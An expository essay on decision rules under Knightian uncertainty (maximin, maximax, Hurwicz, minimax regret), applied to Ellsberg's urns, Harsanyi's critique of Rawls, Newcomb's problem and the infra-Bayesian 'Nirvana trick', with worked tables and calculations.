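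A defender can answer that a person who dreads losing $1,000 shouldn't count each dollar as one unit of utility. With realistic utilities, drawer A would be much worse and the rule would recommend drawer B. But Soares uses the same point to defend expected utility, which can account for this kind of caution without a new rule. Suppose a bet pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die lands on 1, in which case it costs $898. Soares would rather have a certain $100, although the bet's average is a tenth of a cent higher, because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollar helps. If the same figures were utilities, Soares would take the bet, because utilities already include how much a loss hurts.

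Ellsberg's urns are harder to handle this way, because all the bets have the same two prizes. Soares grants that someone maximizing expected utility could imitate the preference for urn A if she were certain that nature would always settle the unknown odds against her, or if she cared only about the least favourable world. Soares finds both attitudes absurd, but accepts defensive play against a real opponent, such as a bookmaker who has scanned the players' brains before offering odds.

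In another of Soares's examples, a tennis match is already over. The chooser has a complicated logical formula that is true if and only if Anabel won, but she hasn't worked out whether it is true. Since her probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, she treats both as admissible. A bookmaker offers her odds of a billion to one on whichever player she likes. For each player, one admissible distribution makes the bet a certain loss, so under the worst-case rule she refuses both bets.

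Much of this result comes from the choice of set. The probability that a coin under a cup has landed heads will also become 0 or 1 once she looks, but that is no reason for her to stop assigning it one half now. Even with the extreme set, under the worst-case rule she would toss a fair coin to decide which player to back. She would then have an even chance of winning a billion times her stake, whoever won the match. Again, she must commit before the toss, because afterwards she would withdraw if she followed the rule.

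Soares also asks the worst-case chooser why she isn't rich, since a player who went by the odds would have won more over many games in which nature turned out to be neutral. Clifton and a co-author, in an essay on whether rationality is a matter of winning, reply that such success gives little guidance. A good record counts in favour of a method only if there is reason to expect that what made it work will continue, and the record alone can't supply that reason. They add that a chooser can avoid certain losses without precise probabilities. She can work out which whole plans her set of probabilities permits, then use the worst-case rule or minimax regret to pick one.

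This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but the charge of waste less well. If urn B has been neutral a thousand times, a chooser who still admits every possible mixture is ignoring evidence. The sensible remedy is to narrow the set, but the rule doesn't specify when. Soares's deeper complaint is that any line between the uncertainty the chooser averages over and the uncertainty she guards against is arbitrary, because both kinds are in her head and not in the world. Someone who uses the rule needs a reason for drawing the line where she does.

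### Unlikely disasters

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects that the worst-case rule makes ordinary life impossible. Suppose a New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of the New York job is a dull life, and the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends New York however safe the flight is and however good the Chicago job is. For the same reason, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi thinks the rule's basic fault is that it makes behaviour depend entirely on a possible disaster, no matter how unlikely.

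This is decisive against maximin over bare states, at least where the chooser knows something about the probabilities, but it doesn't count in the same way against the worst-case rule with a set of probabilities. Suppose the dull job has a utility of 1, the excellent job 10 and death −10,000. If the chance of a crash is at most 1 in 100,000, the lowest expected utility of the Chicago job is about 9.9, and the rule recommends taking it. The rule would recommend New York only if her set of probabilities included a chance of a crash above roughly 1 in 1,100. The probability of the disaster therefore affects the choice, as Harsanyi says it should.

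Harsanyi's main target was the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Rawls thought they would use maximin and therefore judge a society by its worst-off member. Harsanyi tested this with the example of a doctor who has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, who would gain only a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor should give the dose to the cancer patient, since he is worse off. Harsanyi found this unacceptable.

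According to Sunstein, Rawls thought maximin suitable when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum she can secure, and could face an intolerable outcome under the other options. Rawls didn't recommend it for everyday life. Harsanyi accepts that maximin leads to reasonable choices in some situations, but only because maximizing expected utility would lead to almost the same choices there. Where the two rules differ widely, he thinks maximin is always the wrong one.

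That claim is less secure than the plane example. Harsanyi needs a probability for the disaster to compare the two rules, and under Knightian uncertainty the chooser doesn't have one. Sunstein makes a similar reply to economists who say that maximin presupposes infinite risk aversion. He says their examples state the odds, while maximin is meant for cases where no odds are available.

In an experiment that Sunstein cites, Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked people to choose principles for distributing goods. Most rejected both Rawls's principle, which makes the minimum as high as possible, and simply maximizing the average. They preferred to maximize the average while keeping everyone above a set minimum.

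### When one end of the range is the same

Sunstein turns Rawls's conditions into practical advice for regulators. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example where maximin is attractive. One option leads to either $100 or being shot, and another leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. When the probabilities are unknown, it would be reckless to take the first option for an extra $50. The best-case rule recommends doing so, which is the clearest objection to using it everywhere. Gardiner adds that the worst case must be realistic, since otherwise any far-fetched disaster would decide the choice.

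Cases where avoiding a disaster costs almost nothing may not prove much, because nearly everyone would agree to avoid it. Real precautions can be expensive. Sunstein imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser dangers, some of them 90 percent likely. Each danger is expensive to remove. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the lesser dangers, even the very likely ones.

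He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is and how much the chooser gives up to avoid it. Suppose one option yields between −5 and 10, and another between −6 and 15. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein thinks this makes sense if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters. His numbers can't be utilities, because utilities would already reflect how much the step matters. If they were utilities, the Hurwicz rule would favor the first option only when t was above 5/6. If the −6 stood for a disaster with a utility of −60, any t above 1/12 would be enough.

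The same reasoning supports the best-case rule when the options' worst outcomes are about equally bad. Suppose that allowing a new technology, rather than banning it, could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. Maximin favours the ban. If a loss of $10 million is minor, Sunstein would ignore the difference between the worst cases and compare the best ones. Conversely, the social theorist Jon Elster recommends maximin when the options have the same best outcome.

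But neither argument supports a pure rule. When two acts have the same worst case, every Hurwicz chooser with t below 1 prefers the one with the better best case, and when they have the same best case, every chooser with t above 0 prefers the one with the better worst case. So Sunstein's and Elster's advice is consistent with any mixture of pessimism and optimism. The disagreement is about cases where one act has the better best case and another has the better worst case, and Sunstein thinks no simple rule is defensible for these.

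### Bets on one's own acts

Optimism has a much stronger justification when the chooser controls what she is betting on. In *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, Blackwell (2023) studies decisions in which the states may depend on the acts, and must therefore consider bets on the chooser's own acts. He argues that maximax is the only reasonable rule when a bet depends purely on those acts. She should take the bet with the highest possible payoff and then perform the act that wins it.

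Suppose an agent is offered two bets. One pays 5 if she stands up and 0 if she stays seated, and the other pays 3 in either case. The worst-case rule recommends the second bet, as though standing up were a matter of luck. But she can simply stand up, so she should take the first bet and do so. We also can't infer anything from her choice of bet about how likely she thought she was to stand up, only that she saw which act would pay more.

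Blackwell notes that the choice is more complicated when the payoff also depends on something outside her control. Suppose a bet pays 1 if she stays seated. If she stands, she wins 10 when a coin lands heads and loses 10 when it lands tails. She knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, so standing has an expected utility between −4 and 4. She can't choose how the coin lands, so she still needs a rule for it. Under the worst-case rule, she stays seated and the bet is worth 1 to her. Under the best-case rule, she stands and it is worth 4. The bet is therefore better than a certain 3 only if she is both free to choose her act and optimistic about the coin. Blackwell's argument supports optimism about what she controls, but it doesn't settle which rule she should use for the coin.

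### Optimists in games, and in surveys

Other people's choices are neither under the chooser's control nor a matter of blind chance. Guarino and Ziegler study games in which a player has no probabilities for what her opponents will do, only a list of the actions she thinks possible. An optimist judges each of her own actions by its best result against the list, and a pessimist by its worst. Suppose a player's payoffs are:

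| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 2 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 3 |

An optimist who thinks both of her opponent's actions are possible plays top or bottom, and a pessimist who thinks the same plays middle. Suppose that an observer doesn't know which of the opponent's actions the player thinks are possible. An optimist's action always has the highest payoff available against at least one of the opponent's actions, the one that gives her best case. Middle never has the highest payoff, so no optimist plays it. A pessimist can also play top or bottom, because she may be sure that the opponent will play left, or sure that he will play right, and her worst and best cases are then the same. A pessimist might therefore play any action that an optimist might play.

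Guarino and Ziegler prove that this still holds when all players share the attitude, believe that the others share it, believe that the others believe it, and so on. The actions that remain possible for optimists are a subset of those that remain possible for pessimists. An observer can therefore predict optimists' actions more precisely, but this is no evidence that optimists do better. The player who chooses top is counting on her opponent to play left, and she gets nothing if he plays right. Guarino and Ziegler find that shared optimism is essentially the same as what the economist Muhamet Yildiz called wishful thinking.

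If the payoffs are sums of money, pessimists are left with the same actions as infinitely risk-averse players, and optimists with the same actions as infinitely risk-seeking ones. This explains why economists interpret maximin as infinite risk aversion. Sunstein's reply still holds, because two people can behave alike for different reasons, but an observer who sees only their behaviour may be unable to tell those reasons apart.

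Neither pessimism nor optimism has a majority in measurements of people's attitudes. Zimpelmann and co-authors sorted a broad sample of the Dutch population into four types, each with 20 to 30 percent of the people. One type came close to maximizing expected utility. Two others responded only weakly to differences in likelihood, and one of these avoided unknown odds while the other sought them out. The remaining people made so many errors that their attitude was hard to determine. Attitudes were stable over time and much the same for questions about financial markets and about climate change. They also predicted who held risky assets, so they aren't just a product of artificial questions about urns. But a common and stable preference can still be unwise, and the survey covers only what people do.

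### Turning a Hurwicz choice into a worst-case choice

With two states, a moderately pessimistic Hurwicz chooser is equivalent to a worst-case chooser with a narrower range of probabilities. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, found a construction that works for any number of states and any t, but it reproduces only the Hurwicz chooser's choice, not its full ranking of the options.

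Let P be the chooser's set of probability distributions, and let a* be an act that the Hurwicz rule recommends. Let m* be the distribution in P under which a* has its highest expected utility, and let Q be the set of mixtures t × p + (1 − t) × m* for all p in P. Any act that the worst-case rule recommends on Q is also optimal under the Hurwicz rule on P.

The proof uses low(a) and high(a) for the lowest and highest expected utility of act a on P, and E(m*, a) for its expected utility under m*. The Hurwicz score of a is H(a) = t × low(a) + (1 − t) × high(a). In the new set, only the p part of each mixture varies, so the lowest expected utility of a is W(a) = t × low(a) + (1 − t) × E(m*, a).

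1. Because m* belongs to P, E(m*, a) is at most high(a). So W(a) is at most H(a) for every act.
2. For a* the two are equal, because m* is the distribution that is best for a*. So W(a*) = H(a*).
3. No act has a higher H than a*, so no act has a higher W than a* either. The worst-case rule on the new set therefore recommends a*.
4. If another act b ties with a* on the new set, then W(b) = H(a*). Since H(b) is at least W(b) and at most H(a*), b is also optimal under the Hurwicz rule.

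Troffaes's coin shows the construction at work, because his acts do best at different ends of the range. With the chance of heads between 0.28 and 0.70, b2, the bet on tails, has its best case at 0.28, while b1 and b3, which pay more on heads, have theirs at 0.70. Let t be 0.1, which makes the chooser very optimistic. The Hurwicz rule recommends b2, so m* is the distribution with a 0.28 chance of heads. Mixing it into the whole set with a weight of 0.9 leaves a range from 0.28 to 0.322. If b2 were not available, the rule would recommend b3, m* would be at 0.70, and the new range would run from 0.658 to 0.70:

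| | Hurwicz score, t = 0.1 | Lowest expected utility, 0.28 to 0.322 | Lowest expected utility, 0.658 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 2.632 | 1.12 | 2.632 |
| **b2** | 2.712 | 2.712 | not available |
| **b3** | 2.658 | 2.28 | 2.658 |
| **b4** | 2.195 | 2.195 | 1.25 |
| **b5** | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

In each case the worst-case rule on the new range recommends the same act as the Hurwicz rule. But the chooser must rebuild the range whenever the menu changes. If b2 were removed and she kept the range from 0.28 to 0.322, the worst-case rule would recommend b5, while the Hurwicz rule would recommend b3. A small change in utilities can also require a new range. If b2's utility on tails were 3.9 instead of 4, its Hurwicz score would fall to about 2.644, b3 would have the highest score, and the range would jump from one end to the other.

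The new set depends on the menu because m* is defined in terms of the act that the Hurwicz rule recommends. One must know that act before finding m*, so the construction doesn't make the decision easier to reach. Nor does the new set describe the chooser's evidence about the coin, since removing b2 from the menu changes the set but nothing about the coin.

No fixed set lets the worst-case rule reproduce the Hurwicz ranking in general. Under maximax, the acts that pay 4, 0, 0 and 0, 4, 0 across three states tie, but a coin toss between them ranks lower. A worst-case chooser with a fixed set never ranks a toss below two acts that tie. Kosoy's construction avoids this problem by favouring one of the tied acts. If a* is the act that pays in state 1, then m* makes state 1 certain, and the act that pays in state 2 is now worth 0. That second act was optimal under the Hurwicz rule, but the worst-case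 rule on the new set doesn't recommend it, so the result holds in only one direction.

Kosoy's interest in the construction comes from learning theory, where a learner often starts with a *simplicity prior*, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A set of probabilities can have this bias too. Kosoy argues that if the utility function has a short description and t isn't too small, the new set is still a simplicity prior. A Hurwicz learner would then be essentially equivalent to a worst-case learner, and a theory of worst-case choice would cover both.

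The argument is only a sketch, and Kosoy points out two limits. The new set narrows as t shrinks, and at t = 0 it contains only m*, so the learner is simply maximizing expected utility. And if the utility function has a long description, the new set can be a badly biased simplicity prior. The reduction lets someone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule express her choice as a worst-case choice, by including in her probabilities the distribution most favourable to the act she was going to choose anyway. Kosoy doesn't offer it as a reason to adopt the rule.

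## Putting a predictor into the decision table

The worst-case and best-case rules seem natural for a chooser who has no probability for the forecast in Newcomb's problem. If the chooser treats the forecast like any other unknown state, such as tomorrow's weather, both rules lead to taking both boxes, so neither pessimism nor optimism explains why some people leave the small prize behind.

### The forecast as an ordinary state

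Here is Newcomb's table again, with each act's score under five rules:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Equal weights | Maximin | Maximax | Hurwicz | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10t | 1 |
| **Take two boxes** | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 11 − 10t | 0 |

Every rule selects two-boxing. Taking both boxes pays 1 more than one-boxing in each column, so its average, its minimum, its maximum and any weighted average of its minimum and maximum are all 1 higher, and it never causes regret. Narrowing the forecast's probability to a range doesn't change this lead, so even E-admissibility and maximality, which often permit several acts, exclude one-boxing.

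Schmidtz and Wright relabel the columns "forecast right" and "forecast wrong". Two-boxing then no longer dominates, but the rules still recommend it. Each act has the same two payoffs as before, so the first four scores don't change. The largest regret is now 11 for one-boxing, when the forecast is wrong, and 9 for two-boxing, when it is right. To favour one box, the chooser has to use some information about how often the predictor is right, and none of these rules uses any when applied to bare states.

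### The same table with an extortionist

Dominance reasoning fails in a case from the philosopher James Joyce, retold by Blackwell, in the same way it failed for the student who decided not to study. A driver who is late for a meeting parks in a rough neighbourhood, and a man offers to "protect" her car for $10. She has heard that people who refuse come back to a smashed windshield and that people who pay don't. A new windshield costs $400.

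| | Windshield broken | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −410 | −10 |
| **Refuse** | −400 | 0 |

Refusing is $10 better in either column, so it dominates, and all five rules recommend it. This is plainly bad advice. Blackwell supposes that the man breaks the windshield with probability 1/10 if she pays and 9/10 if she refuses, so paying costs her $50 on average and refusing costs her $360.

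Adding 410 to every entry makes the payoffs 0 and 400 for paying, and 10 and 410 for refusing. These are the payoffs of a Newcomb problem with a small prize of 10 and a large prize of 400, where paying corresponds to one-boxing and an intact windshield to a full box. So we can't tell from the payoffs alone whether dominance reasoning is sound. We also need to know how the state depends on the act.

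Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, recounts that Bar-Hillel and Margalit defended one-boxing in 1972 by arguing that dominance loses its appeal when acts affect the states. Two-boxers accept this principle but deny that it applies to Newcomb's problem. The driver's refusal causes the man to break the windshield, but taking both boxes does not cause the box to be empty.

The two theories disagree if the story is changed. Suppose the man first guesses from the driver's face whether she will pay, and an accomplice smashes the windshield if the guess is that she will refuse. The man asks for the money only afterward. If his guesses are right nine times in ten, the probabilities are the same as before. The evidential theory still recommends paying, because paying is good evidence that the windshield is intact. The causal theory now recommends refusing, because paying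 the $10 can no longer protect the windshield. Someone who thinks the driver should obviously keep her money here has a reason to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Blackwell treats both theories as *suppositional*. The chooser supposes that she performs an act, revises her probabilities accordingly, and calculates the act's expected utility from the revised probabilities. The theories differ only in how she revises. Take a chooser who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and who faces a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time:

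| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes one box** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **She takes two boxes** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If she supposes evidentially that she takes one box, she discards the second row and rescales the first to sum to 1, which makes the chance of a full box 0.9. If she supposes it causally, she adds each probability in the second row to the one above it, because her act can't alter the contents, and the chance of a full box is 0.5. One-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing 2 by the evidential calculation, while one-boxing is worth 5 and two-boxing 6 by the causal one.

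### How accurate the predictor must be

Let a be the probability that the opaque box is full, supposing that she takes one box, and let b be the same probability supposing that she takes both. One-boxing is worth 10a and two-boxing is worth 10b + 1, so one-boxing is better exactly when a − b is more than 0.1, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. On the causal theory, a and b are equal, so two-boxing is better. On the evidential theory, a predictor that is right with probability R for both acts makes a equal to R and b equal to 1 − R. Then a − b is 2R − 1, and the threshold is again an accuracy of 0.55.

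*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) shows how such a gap can arise even when neither the forecast nor the choice influences the other. Its model starts with the two as independent coin tosses, then adds the information that they match with probability 0.8. This makes each evidence about the other, and conditioning on the choice gives an expected payoff of 8 for taking one box and 3 for taking two.

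In an experiment with the same payoffs, the learning program built by Aryal and colleagues took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. The program follows the worst-case rule, but the rule's pessimism did not affect this result, because they gave the program the payoffs and the exact accuracy, which left no Knightian uncertainty. The program could take one box because its probability for the forecast depended on its own policy.

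A predictor's good overall record doesn't guarantee that a and b differ, an observation Neal credits to Isaac Levi. Suppose 95 percent of people take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing. It is right 95 percent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. The opaque box is empty whatever anyone chooses, so taking both is better on either theory.

A predictor's record may not apply to a particular chooser, even if it is equally good for both groups. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle is right 99 percent of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so the evidential theory also recommends taking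 both. Neal therefore requires the accuracy to hold given everything the chooser knows about herself. He adds that this is easier to believe of a predictor that is right 99.99 percent of the time. If it is right only 90 percent of the time, she may suspect that she is among the unusual 10 percent it gets wrong.

### An uncertain accuracy

A chooser who can't tell how typical she is may have only a range for the accuracy. The following worked calculations apply the rules to such a range. They assume that she supposes acts evidentially, and that the accuracy R lies between l and h and is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 10R, which lies between 10l and 10h. Two-boxing is worth 11 − 10R, which lies between 11 − 10h and 11 − 10l. The rules recommend one box under these conditions:

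- maximin: 10l > 11 − 10h
- maximax: 10h > 11 − 10l
- Hurwicz: t × 10l + (1 − t) × 10h > t × (11 − 10h) + (1 − t) × (11 − 10l)
- minimax regret: 11 − 20l < 20h − 11

All four conditions reduce to l + h > 1.1. In the Hurwicz condition, collecting the terms on one side gives t × (10l + 10h − 11) + (1 − t) × (10l + 10h − 11), and since the two brackets are the same, t drops out. The regret condition treats each possible accuracy as a state. One-boxing falls furthest short at the lowest accuracy, by 11 − 20l, and two-boxing falls furthest short at the highest, by 20h − 11. (If 0.55 is outside the range, one act is better throughout and has no regret, and l + h > 1.1 still gives the right answer.)

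The chooser's attitude makes no difference because a rise in accuracy raises the value of one-boxing by exactly as much as it lowers the value of two-boxing. All four rules therefore give the choice that would be best if the accuracy were at the midpoint of its range. If the accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9, one-boxing is worth 5 to 9 and two-boxing 2 to 6, so both pessimists and optimists take one box. If it is between 0.3 and 0.7, they all take both boxes.

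A chooser who knows nothing about the predictor's accuracy has the range from 0 to 1, so l + h = 1. To favor taking only one box, l + h must exceed 1 plus the ratio of the small prize to the large one. This threshold is always more than 1, however large the large prize is, so she takes both boxes under every rule, even though she counts her act as evidence. She would take only one box if she had enough reason to think that the predictor does better than chance.

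Maximality is less decisive than the other rules: it permits both acts whenever 0.55 lies strictly inside the range, because each act is then better at some admissible accuracy. With a range of 0.5 to 0.9, the chooser may take one box or two. The other rules pick one-boxing because they give the two ends of the range the same weight in both acts, and that weighting comes from the rules, not from evidence about the predictor.

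### Different accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers

The symmetry breaks down if the chooser knows more about the predictor's success with one group than with the other. Suppose most earlier players took both boxes. She then has a long record of forecasts about two-boxers and only a few about one-boxers. In a second worked calculation, let the accuracy lie between 0.2 and 1 for people who take one box, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for people who take two:

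| | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 2 | 10 |
| **Take two boxes** | 4 | 5 |

The choice now depends on the chooser's attitude to uncertainty. The pessimist compares 2 with 4 and takes both boxes, while the optimist compares 10 with 5 and takes one. A Hurwicz chooser scores one-boxing at 10 − 8t and two-boxing at 5 − t, so she takes one box if t is below 5/7. If any combination of accuracies in the two ranges is possible, one-boxing can fall short by at most 3 and two-boxing by at most 6, so a chooser who follows minimax regret takes one box.

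Whether the optimist takes one box or both depends on the ranges. If they are swapped, so that one-boxing is worth 6 to 7 and two-boxing 1 to 9, the pessimist takes one box and the optimist takes both. In these examples, the pessimist prefers the act whose value she knows more precisely, and the optimist prefers the one that could turn out better.

The pessimist one-boxes when the lowest accuracy for one-boxers and the highest accuracy for two-boxers add up to more than 1.1. The optimist applies the same threshold to the sum of the highest accuracy for one-boxers and the lowest for two-boxers. When the two groups share a range, these sums are equal. Someone who supposes acts causally takes both boxes whatever the accuracies, because she gives the forecast the same probability whichever act she considers.

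### Imprecise beliefs in causal and evidential theories

Blackwell asks whether a standard way of representing imprecise beliefs works when states depend on acts. The method describes a chooser by her *desirable gambles*, the ones she would accept over her present position. A credal set can generate this list by counting a gamble as desirable if its expected utility is positive under every distribution in the set. The usual form of the method assumes that the states are independent of the acts.

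One way to extend it is to keep the list that expresses the chooser's actual beliefs and find a gamble to represent each act. She should then prefer one act to another exactly when the difference between their gambles is desirable. Blackwell proves that this is possible only for theories that revise probabilities by *general imaging*. General imaging moves the probability of each possibility to possibilities in which she performs the act, and divides it in proportions that don't depend on how likely the original possibility was. Moving the two-boxing row into the one-boxing row, column by column, is an example. The main versions of causal decision theory revise in this way. Conditioning generally isn't a form of general imaging, because its rescaling depends on the total probability of the row she keeps. In the extortion case the two kinds of revision agree, so the method works for both theories.

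The alternative is to use a different list of gambles, which need not express the chooser's beliefs. For each distribution in the credal set, Blackwell takes the revised probabilities for each act and combines them as if the chooser were equally likely to perform any of the acts. The gamble for an act pays the act's utility if she performs it and nothing otherwise. This construction works for every suppositional theory, including the evidential one. The equal chances are a fiction, as Blackwell stresses, used only to store all the chooser's comparisons between acts in one list. The result shows that an evidential chooser can have consistent preferences even if her beliefs are imprecise, but it does not give anyone a reason to choose evidentially.

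Blackwell's chooser prefers one act to another only when it has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in her set. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential chooser who puts the predictor's accuracy between 0.6 and 0.9 prefers to take one box, but one who puts it between 0.5 and 0.9 has no preference. A causal chooser always prefers to take both boxes.

These comparisons must use the same distribution for both acts. Blackwell also tries to build the list from her separate judgements about each act, which gives a stricter test. Apart from some special cases involving zero or a change of sign, she prefers an act only if its lowest value is above the other act's highest. If a causal chooser puts the chance of a full box between 0.3 and 0.7, her ranges for the two acts, 3 to 7 and 4 to 8, overlap. She then has no preference, even though two-boxing is worth 1 more at every probability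 in that range. The dominance argument relies on the box being the same for both acts, and separate ranges omit that information.

A chooser may also be unsure which theory is right. Blackwell lets her keep a set of revision rules and a set of probabilities, and she prefers an act only if it is better under every combination. If she is undecided between the causal and the evidential rule, she will pay the extortionist, because both rules recommend paying. In Newcomb's problem, she has no preference when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55.

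The worst-case and best-case rules could settle her choice. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate and she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, one-boxing is worth 9 on the evidential theory and 5 on the causal theory, while two-boxing is worth 2 and 6 respectively. The pessimist compares the lower values, 5 and 2, and the optimist compares the higher values, 9 and 6, so both take one box. But the causal values depend on how likely she thinks she is to one-box. If she is almost certain that she will take both boxes, the causal values are about 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, so the pessimist takes both boxes and the optimist takes one. It would be odd for her expectation about her own choice to justify that choice.

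### What the predictor knows and what it can change

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, relates the gap between a and b to what the predictor knows. His predictor starts from the same prior probabilities as the chooser and has all her information and possibly more. It estimates the probability that she will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The chooser doesn't know the estimate. Let p be her own probability that she will take one box, and let v be the variance of the predictor's estimate as she sees it. Hoang's calculation gives:

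- a = p + v/p
- b = p − v/(1 − p)
- a − b = v/(p(1 − p))

For example, suppose p is 0.5 and she thinks the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The variance is 0.04 and the gap is 0.16, so one-boxing is worth 5.8 and two-boxing 5.2. If the estimate is 0.4 or 0.6 instead, the gap is only 0.04, so one-boxing is worth 5.2 and two-boxing 5.8. She should take both boxes if the predictor knows no more than she does, since there is then no gap, and only one if the predictor is almost certain what she will do, since the gap is then close to 1.

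On this account, the right choice depends on how much better the predictor knows the agent than she knows herself. That fits the game-show contestant, who could work out the forecast from what she already knew. However, Hoang conditions on the act, so a causal decision theorist can accept the algebra and still reject the recommendation.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds a payoff gap between evidential and causal decision theory that a causal theorist can recognise. In his model the act has no effect on the forecast, but the chooser's decision theory may have one, because it could show in her body language or brain activity. He asks which theory a policy-maker should teach the population. Assuming that evidential choosers take one box and causal choosers take both, he compares how often the predictor would forecast two-boxing under each theory.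 Teaching the evidential theory yields more money if the difference between these two rates is greater than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is 0.1 here. Many causal theorists already grant that it would pay to become a one-boxer in advance, so this result needn't change their view of the choice itself.

In Weber's version, the chooser assigns probability c to the possibility that the predictor can see her choice and then change the contents to match. Taking one box instead of both therefore raises the chance that the box is full by c, so one-boxing is better when c is above 0.1, or above 0.001 with the usual dollar amounts. One-boxing is also better under the causal theory, since the choice can now influence the contents. But Weber drops the condition that nobody touches the boxes after the forecast, so his solution suits a chooser who suspects a trick and doesn't answer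 the original question for someone who is sure there is none.

Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would give the chooser a similar kind of influence. He says the predictor could achieve it only by simulating the chooser's thoughts in detail. The chooser then couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that the causal theory recommends one box in that case, although he defends two-boxing against any predictor that could exist today.

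Weber also considers choosers whose utility isn't proportional to money. The required value of c then depends on whether the box was already full. If the prizes are $10 and $1 and utility is the square root of money, c must be at least about 0.07 if the box was full and 0.32 if it was empty. This difference comes from risk aversion about money, which is distinct from pessimism about unknown probabilities.

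Suppose that payoffs are again in utility and that she knows neither the original contents nor the exact value of c, only that c lies between l and h. Taking one box is worth at least 10l and at most 10. Taking both is worth at least 1 and at most 11 − 10l. The pessimist, the optimist and every Hurwicz chooser in between take one box exactly when l is above 0.1. Minimax regret requires only that l + h be above 0.2. If c could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, her regret could be as high as 1 from taking one box and 4 from taking both, so she takes one box under minimax regret and both under the other rules.

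## Valuing a wrong prediction: heaven for the pessimist, hell for the optimist

If the chooser treats the prediction as an ordinary unknown state, she takes both boxes under every rule. If she thinks the predictor is reliable but has no probability for its accuracy, she can represent its reliability in the payoffs instead. She assigns a very high value to every outcome with a wrong prediction if she follows the worst-case rule, and a very low value if she follows the best-case rule. Only the payoffs from correct predictions then affect her choice, and she takes one box.

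### One environment for each forecast

The pessimist's version comes from infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy and Appel call it the Nirvana trick. They needed it because a hypothesis in reinforcement learning, as Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, describes what a program will observe after each of its acts. Such a hypothesis can't directly express that something in the environment has already predicted the act. The program can't work out the prediction itself either, because a predictor that simulates the program must be more complex than the program. Kosoy therefore leaves the prediction entirely uncertain and represents the predictor's accuracy through the payoffs.

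For Newcomb's problem, the steps are:

1. List one environment for each act that the predictor may have forecast. In one environment the opaque box is full, and in the other it is empty. Neither environment reacts to what the chooser does.
2. Combine each act with each environment. Where the act matches the forecast, keep the payoff, which is 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing.
3. Where the act doesn't match the forecast, replace the payoff with a heaven value, say 100.
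4. Apply the worst-case rule.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| **Take two boxes** | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule recommends taking one box, because the worst outcome is then worth 10, compared with 1 for taking both. Mispredictions are worth 100, so they are never the worst outcome and don't affect either score.

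Neither environment reacts to the choice, but the choice determines which environment is the worst case. If she takes one box, the worst case is the environment with the full box, and if she takes both, it is the one with the empty box. Taking the minimum therefore restores the link between act and forecast that the first step removed. Infra-Bayesian writers often describe the minimum as an adversary called Murphy, who makes sure the forecast is right to keep the chooser out of heaven. Appel warns readers not to reason about Murphy as a real opponent, since the name only stands for taking a minimum.

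Only one of the two replacements affects the pessimist's decision. In the original table, she took both boxes because one-boxing could leave her with an empty box and a payoff of 0. Changing that 0 to 100 removes her reason. Replacing the 11 makes no difference because the worst case of two-boxing is 1 either way.

### The optimist's version

Heaven is no use to an optimist, whose best case would then be a misprediction whatever she did. A reader of the infra-Bayesian posts asked whether the trick would fail under any treatment of Knightian uncertainty other than the worst case. Appel replied that best-case reasoning has a counterpart, in which the chooser goes to hell if the predictor gets her wrong. With a hell value of −100, the table is:

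| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 10 | −100 | 10 |
| **Take two boxes** | −100 | 1 | 1 |

The best case is now always a correct forecast, and the scores are again 10 and 1. This time the replacement that matters is the one for taking both boxes when the predictor expected one-boxing. The optimist used to take both boxes in the hope of this outcome, which was worth 11, but it now has the hell value.

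The pessimist with a heaven value and the optimist with a hell value both count on a correct forecast, but they can still disagree about anything else that is uncertain. Suppose a full box may hold anything from 0.5 to 10, and two-boxing still pays 1 if the forecast is right. The pessimist compares 0.5 with 1 and takes both boxes, while the optimist compares 10 with 1 and takes only one.

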